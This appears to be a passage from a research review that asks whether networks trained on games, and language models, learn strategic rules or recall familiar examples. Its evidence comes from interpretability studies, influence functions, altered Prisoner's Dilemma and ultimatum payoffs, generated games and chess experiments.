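The researchers then changed the network's plans in levels designed to have a short route and a long one. They altered the activations to remove the short route from the plan and encourage the first step of the long one. In the most successful tests, the player took the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% after random changes of similar size. When the routes were for a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

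*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a similar network. The network has grids of activations that correspond to directions. For example, a high value at one square of a "right" grid means the player will push a box right from there. One set of weights extends each path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it so another path can replace it.

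Clearing the stored values in the 59 grids that hold plans reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues also used their account to improve the network, which had trained only on 10×10 levels. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40×40 level.

This is the most complete description of a general procedure in these studies, and recalling similar levels would not explain it well. The network's design helped. It applies the same weights at every square, so a rule learned in one place automatically works everywhere. The network plans several moves ahead, but Sokoban has only one player, so it never has to predict what someone else will do.

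### Tracing an answer to training examples

Another approach is to look for the training examples responsible for an answer. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) defines an example's influence as how much including it in training changes the chance of a correct answer. The more a network needs to train on an example to get that same example right, the more it has memorised it.

If researchers retrained separately for each example, they would need around 200,000 networks to estimate the influence of all 2,000 of Zizzo and Sgroi's games with a standard deviation of 0.1. If each network instead trained on a random subset of the games, about 100 would be enough, because researchers could reuse the same networks for every game, comparing those that trained on it with those that didn't.

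Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Let x be a training game, z a new game, and N the number of training games:

1. Calculate the gradient ∇ℓ(x), which lists how the error on x changes with each weight.
2. Estimate how the weights would change if training had left out x, using Δw ≈ H⁻¹∇ℓ(x)/N. The matrix H describes how the training error curves around the final weights.
3. Multiply each weight's change by the matching entry in ∇ℓ(z) and add the results. The total estimates how much the error on z would rise without x.
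4. Repeat for every training game and rank the results.

According to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), this method assumes that the training error has a single bowl-shaped minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks rarely meet these conditions, so retraining is a useful check on the highest-ranked examples.

If a network relied on recall, a few training games with similar payoffs would strongly influence each answer, and leaving them out would often change it. The network that learned to double numbers from the examples 1→2 and 2→4 would have learned the same rule from either example alone. Leaving one out doesn't change its answers, so neither example has any influence, although both contribute to Domingos's kernel sum. By contrast, a nearest-neighbour predictor given an input of 100 would answer 4 with both examples and 2 without the second.

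However, the low influence of any single training game doesn't prove that a network has learned a rule. A predictor that stores several nearly identical games will give the same answer after one of them is removed. With a billion training games, researchers would have to remove whole groups of similar games to detect this kind of recall, which is another removal test.

Results from language models mostly show that any single training example has little influence. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) finds that for most new texts, the influence of each training text is close to zero. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) finds no clear copying in a model's ordinary answers, apart from famous quotations. Its method did detect obvious cases of memorised text, but it could have missed subtler copying.

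*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) compares how pretraining documents influence a model's answers to mathematical and factual questions. Documents that influenced the answer to one mathematical question tended to influence answers to others that needed the same procedure with different numbers. Individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones. This pattern is consistent with the model having learned a procedure, although similar formatting explained some of the pattern.

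### Nearest neighbours in a hidden layer

Researchers can also use the network's own activations to measure how similar two games are. They record one layer's activations for every training game and for a new game, then find the training game whose activations are closest to the new game's. If that training game's answer matches the network's choice in the new game, even when that choice is wrong, the network may seem to be copying.

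But late layers would produce such matches however the network solved the games. The final layers turn activations into an action, so two games with nearly identical activations just before the output will nearly always lead to the same action. Even a network that checked each cell for an equilibrium would show perfect agreement in those layers, because the activations would already contain the result. The same applies to Hahn and Chater's artificial similarity measure, which counts two games as identical if a rule gives them the same answer.

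A better test would be to label a few training games with the wrong equilibrium action and see whether the network repeats the error on new games that are close to them in an early layer. A network that copies similar examples should repeat it, while one that has learned a rule might memorise the wrong answers as exceptions without extending them to other games.

Neighbours can also show which features most shape a network's representations. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models to play Tic-Tac-Toe. In the middle layers of the best model, boards at the same stage of the game lay close together, while boards with the same strategic situation, such as a threat to block, grouped much more weakly. A board's neighbours in those layers would therefore be a poor guide to the right move. These groupings come from a two-dimensional summary of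 the activations, though, so strategic information could be present in other directions.

### Networks trained on payoff tables

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to examine the internal computation of a network trained on payoff tables. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) trains a language model on newly generated games, but scores it by how far its proposed strategies are from equilibrium. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) examines activations, but in a general-purpose language model playing the prisoner's dilemma.

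In that study, a probe identified the opponent's past behavior with perfect accuracy, but the prompt included that information, so the score proves little. The researchers did not report a score for the equilibrium action. The model preferred to defect in all 100 prompts, so there were no examples of another choice for a probe to distinguish from defection.

A study of payoff tables would face a similar problem. In the 3×3 example game, L2 chooses M because a Naive column player would choose C. A probe might find that prediction in the network's activations. But a Naive column player chooses the column with the highest total payoff for itself, and a linear probe could calculate that from the raw table. Since the probe could score perfectly without the network, a perfect score on the activations would not show that the network had computed the prediction.

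Researchers could learn more by altering the activations until the probe reads R instead of C, while leaving the payoffs unchanged. A network that predicts the opponent's action and then responds to it should switch from M to B, the best response to R. They could repeat this in many games where the best response to the altered prediction differs from the original choice. A network that copies answers or adds up separate tendencies might also change its choice, but it would be unlikely to pick the new best response every time.

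## Language models: famous games and altered ones

Unlike the networks in the previous sections, which learned from games, language models learn mostly from text, including a great deal of writing about a few famous games. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting is dominant, textbooks give the name, a story about two suspects, the usual payoffs and the answer. A model can therefore play this game well by recognising it and repeating what people have written about it, without comparing payoffs or working out a best response.

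Models do supply remembered details. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told models only how each player ranks the outcomes, and the models usually filled in the standard payoffs in their written reasoning. Defecting is dominant in every Prisoner's Dilemma, so one remembered answer fits every version of the game. This weakens the argument in *CHBench* (2025), a test of strategic reasoning, that classic games can't leak from the training text because each name covers a whole class of games.

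### Keeping the story and changing the payoffs

To separate recall from reasoning, researchers can keep the story and the names of the actions but change the payoffs so that the famous answer is wrong. In this example, each player's payoffs from the two actions trade places:

| Player's own action | Payoff if the other cooperates | Payoff if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard game: cooperate | 3 | 0 |
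| Standard game: defect | 5 | 1 |
| Altered game: cooperate | 5 | 1 |
| Altered game: defect | 3 | 0 |

Cooperating is the dominant strategy in the altered game. A player who defects because they remember that rational players defect will lose 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

The altered game isn't enough by itself, because people often cooperate in experiments with the standard game, and the training text describes that too. A model that cooperates whenever it recognises the story would choose correctly in the altered game without looking at the payoffs. Researchers therefore need both versions:

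| Player | Standard game | Altered game |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons from the payoffs | Defect | Cooperate |
| Recalls the textbook answer | Defect | Defect |
| Recalls that people cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

A player who chooses correctly in both versions may still not be thinking about the opponent. Naive also chooses the dominant action in each version, because that action averages a payoff of 3 and the other averages 1.5.

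Researchers also use other alterations:

| Alteration | Reasoning from payoffs predicts | Recall predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the actions | Same choice | Choice may change |
| Tell a different story | Same choice | Choice depends on the story |
| List the actions in another order | Same choice | Choice may change if the model relies on the usual layout |
| Generate a new game | Play as good as in equally hard famous games | Much worse play |

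### New names and new stories

An early experiment combined new stories with new payoffs. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 four games in five settings, 300 times each. One game, the Prisoner's Delight, has the same structure as the altered game above. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, later read the cooperation rates for two of the settings off the published charts. These are the rates for GPT-4:

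| Game | Meeting between chief executives | Talk between friends |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 98.7% |
| Chicken | 0% | 99.0% |
| Stag hunt | 81.7% | 99.7% |
| Prisoner's Delight | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 responded to the payoffs in the business setting and chose the dominant action in both games that have one. It cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs when the game was between friends, so testing only one setting would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

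*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* changed the wording of the Prisoner's Dilemma one step at a time. Four models from 2024 each played 50 rounds against a copy of themselves and had to answer at once. These are the average cooperation rates:

| Version | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named Prisoner's Dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
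| Name removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs also doubled and raised by 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models were responding to the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". The smallest model appeared to play the named game most strategically, but it cooperated far more often when the name was removed, even though the payoffs were the same. None of the models consistently chose the dominant action when it had a neutral label, so removing the familiar words did not reveal an ability to find it.

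The researchers also examined what Llama-3-8B would choose if it stopped after each layer. With the familiar labels, it leaned towards defecting for about the first three quarters of the layers, then strongly towards cooperating, and the last layer partly reversed this shift. The late shift towards cooperation disappeared when the actions were called Circle and Square, which supports the explanation that the words triggered it.

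Models' choices also depend on the order in which the actions are listed. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve small open-weight models (ones anyone can download). Reversing the order of the two actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and 40 points in a Llama model. Reasoning from payoffs can't explain these drops, but they aren't clear evidence of recall either, since a model might favour whichever action comes first.

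In another game, 24 copies of a model had to agree on a name from a list of ten. Bin Tareaf found that the order of the list can make a model seem to remember the published experiment. When every copy saw the same order, several models agreed almost at once. When each copy got its own order, five of these models still agreed on a name but needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50.

Using more stories makes such accidents less likely to determine the result. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 40 alternative versions of each game, all with the same payoffs, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026) compares 1,535 scenarios to bare payoff tables for the same games.

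### Payoffs that make the famous result unprofitable

Bin Tareaf altered games in steps, first giving them a new story and new action names, then new numbers, and finally payoffs that make the famous result a bad choice. In the last version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating was dominant in all ten rounds. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds every time, but defected in 32% of final rounds. People often defect in the last round of the standard game because the opponent can no longer retaliate. In the altered game, defecting gained nothing, so the model was probably repeating a familiar pattern.

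The ultimatum game is a more precise test. One player proposes how to divide 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, a responder who rejects gets 40 points and should therefore reject any offer below 40. A model that recalls how people usually play would respond differently from one that reasons about the payoffs only when the offer is between roughly 30 and 40.

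Bin Tareaf presented each model with nine offers from 10 to 50 points. Only R1-Distill, the one model trained to reason before answering, put its threshold in the right place. It rejected offers of up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B is the clearest case of recall. Its threshold was close to the human one, and it rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, when it could have had 40.

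Other models showed neither recall nor reasoning. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even taking 10 points when rejecting would have earned 40. A wrong answer in an altered game therefore does not necessarily come from recall. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and the result for reasoning training comes from a single model.

### Games that no textbook contains

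Researchers can avoid famous answers altogether by generating new games. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* used random zero-sum payoff tables without names or stories. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, had solved the textbook games perfectly. Here it had to propose strategies for both players, and it succeeded if their total regret was close to zero in at least one of four attempts:

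| Method | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Choosing the action with the best worst-case payoff | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on solved 2×2 and 3×3 games | 100% | 97% | 61% |

Before training on games, the model did worse than a simple rule. Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered its score further. Some of the failures may have been errors in answer format, since a larger Qwen model gave a valid answer only 8% of the time.

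The trained model's results are good evidence of rule-like generalisation. It had never trained on a 5×5 game, and payoff distance isn't defined between a table of 25 numbers and a table of nine. The researchers also embedded 3×3 games in 12×12 tables by adding actions that players could eliminate as dominated. The model solved about 95% of these but only 7% of ordinary 12×12 games, so it had learned to ignore dominated actions without learning to solve large games in general.

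The four models in the renaming experiment also played 48 random 2×2 games with neutral labels. Qwen2.5-72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% of the games, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none.

Current frontier models do much better on new games. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate two-player betting games with new combinations of cards, rounds and rules. Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, played 40,412 matches across 50 of these games.

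The researchers could calculate exact equilibria for 27 of the games. Against an opponent playing the equilibrium, the five frontier models in this test broke even on average, while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose an action with zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions. It can't have memorised the solutions, because the games were new.

A player can break even without playing an equilibrium strategy, though. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing rock breaks even against an opponent who picks each move with equal probability, but loses every time to one who notices the pattern. The strongest models usually gave the same answer when they should have randomised. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal against the best models by exploiting this.

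The models may also have used general knowledge of poker, since Shadarevian and colleagues aimed to measure such transfer rather than exclude it. Models' results in the 50 games strongly predicted their ranking in ten other generated games (rank correlation 0.96) and in generated games without betting (0.83). The best models' skill was therefore not specific to betting, but these results don't show how much of it consists of explicit reasoning about an opponent.

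### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

Chess lets researchers vary familiarity gradually. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* used three sets of 500 positions: openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, positions reached by ten random moves from each side, and the randomly placed pieces mentioned earlier. These are the shares of illegal moves from two models using little or no written reasoning:

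| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known openings | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Randomly placed pieces | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rules are the same in every position, so a player who applied them reliably would make legal moves in all three sets. The much smaller chess transformer that Mészáros and colleagues trained made mostly legal moves even on boards full of knights. A network can therefore learn the rules from examples, but these language models hadn't learned to apply them reliably when answering immediately.

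The sets differ in more than familiarity. With pieces scattered at random, the player to move will often be in check, which makes most moves illegal. The study also counted unreadable answers as illegal, and these make up nearly half of Claude's illegal total. The pattern remained, though, when the researchers used a second notation. Gemini's results are the better evidence because its answers were almost always readable.

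### What written reasoning changes

A model that answers immediately must choose in a single pass through its layers. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can copy the payoffs, find the best response to each of the opponent's actions, and use these results in later steps. It may then apply a rule that it doesn't apply when it answers immediately.

Written reasoning often changes a model's choices substantially. Llama-3-70B cooperated in every round of the named Prisoner's Dilemma when it answered immediately, but almost never after reasoning step by step. However, the prompt included the statement that mutual defection is the equilibrium, so the model may have followed that instead of working out the answer. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation rate by 99 percentage points.

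In the chess study, more reasoning made GPT-5's moves lose 77% less value in well-known openings and 65% less in positions with randomly placed pieces. Memory is least useful in the random positions, so the improvement there is evidence that reasoning does more than improve recall. The study concludes instead that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because the relative gain per word of reasoning was smaller in unfamiliar positions. This doesn't follow, because GPT-5 wrote about five times as much for the random positions as for the openings, which we would also expect if it were working through harder problems.

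In Shadarevian and colleagues' betting games, a larger reasoning budget improved the average result in all four model families they tested, but the gain was statistically significant only for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Reasoning can also lead a model to treat an altered game as the famous one. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) reversed the payoffs of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without naming the game. GPT-4o (2024) had never defected in the original version. In the reversed version, it defected 70% of the time when it answered at once and 35% of the time when it reasoned first. In its written reasoning, it identified the game as the Prisoner's Dilemma and used some of the usual payoffs instead of those in the prompt.

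### Do the written steps determine the answer?

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) counts models' written explanations as evidence that they reason, along with their distinct playing styles and the novelty of many situations they faced. But a model could write a correct analysis and still choose its move for a different reason.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found a case of this. Six current models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, played a game in which the row player wants to match the column player's choice and the column player wants to avoid a match:

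| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top with probability 1/2 for any k, because this makes the column player indifferent between Left and Right. The column player chooses Left with probability 1/k. With k = 8, all six models chose Top at least 95% of the time after written reasoning, and 96% of people in an earlier experiment also chose Top.

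These choices fit simpler rules. A Naive row player is indifferent when k is 2 and chooses Top when k is 4 or 8, because Top then has the higher average payoff. An L2 column player should therefore switch to Right when k rises from 2 to 4 and keep choosing it at 8. Most of the models chose Left less often at 4 than at 2, with little further change at 8.

Yet the models' explanations were about equilibrium. Foster read a random sample of replies, including 48 from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5 (the last as column player only). In all 48, the model correctly calculated the equilibrium probabilities but then argued for choosing a single action instead of randomizing with those probabilities.

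Part of the problem was randomising. When Foster gave the models a random-number generator, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna came close to equilibrium play. An informed opponent could still gain 4% to 14% against the other four models, mostly because those models often didn't use the generator when they needed it.

Researchers can test the role of written steps more directly by editing them. In the altered Prisoner's Dilemma, they could replace a correct payoff in the model's reasoning with the one from the famous version and let the model continue. If the answer changes to defecting, the written payoff affects the choice. If it doesn't, the model may be using the payoffs in the prompt, or its answer may have been fixed before the edited step. This test is harder to run on the commercial models in Foster's study, because their providers return only summaries of the reasoning.

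### Recall or inattention?

A model might fail on an altered game because it overlooked the change, even if it could have reasoned correctly about the new payoffs. People make the same mistake when they skim a familiar puzzle. A model might also detect the change but treat it as an error and answer as if the user had meant the original game.

Altered puzzles show that models sometimes reuse a familiar solution where it no longer applies. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, found that GPT-4 did consistently worse on unusual versions of 11 tasks, though it retained some ability. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit problem in which the first pair is permanently infertile. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the usual growth pattern. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) finds that models keep the old reasoning more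 often than not when a familiar puzzle changes.

Such failures may be less common than these collections suggest. The people who altered the puzzles for *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) were told to start again if large models no longer gave the original puzzle's answer. This method is good for finding examples of the failure, but not for estimating how often it occurs.

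If a model answers as if it were playing the famous version of a game, despite different payoffs in the prompt, it is relying on recall, whether or not it could have reasoned. The objection therefore concerns only what models are able to do. Researchers can check for inattention by asking the model to state the payoffs after it has chosen. They can also use generated games, which have no familiar version for the model to confuse them with.

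Overlooking a rule change also doesn't explain every error. Qwen3-32B had no acceptance threshold in the standard ultimatum game and showed one only when rejecting an offer paid 40 points. The new payoff must have affected its choices, but the threshold was at the value familiar from experiments with people.
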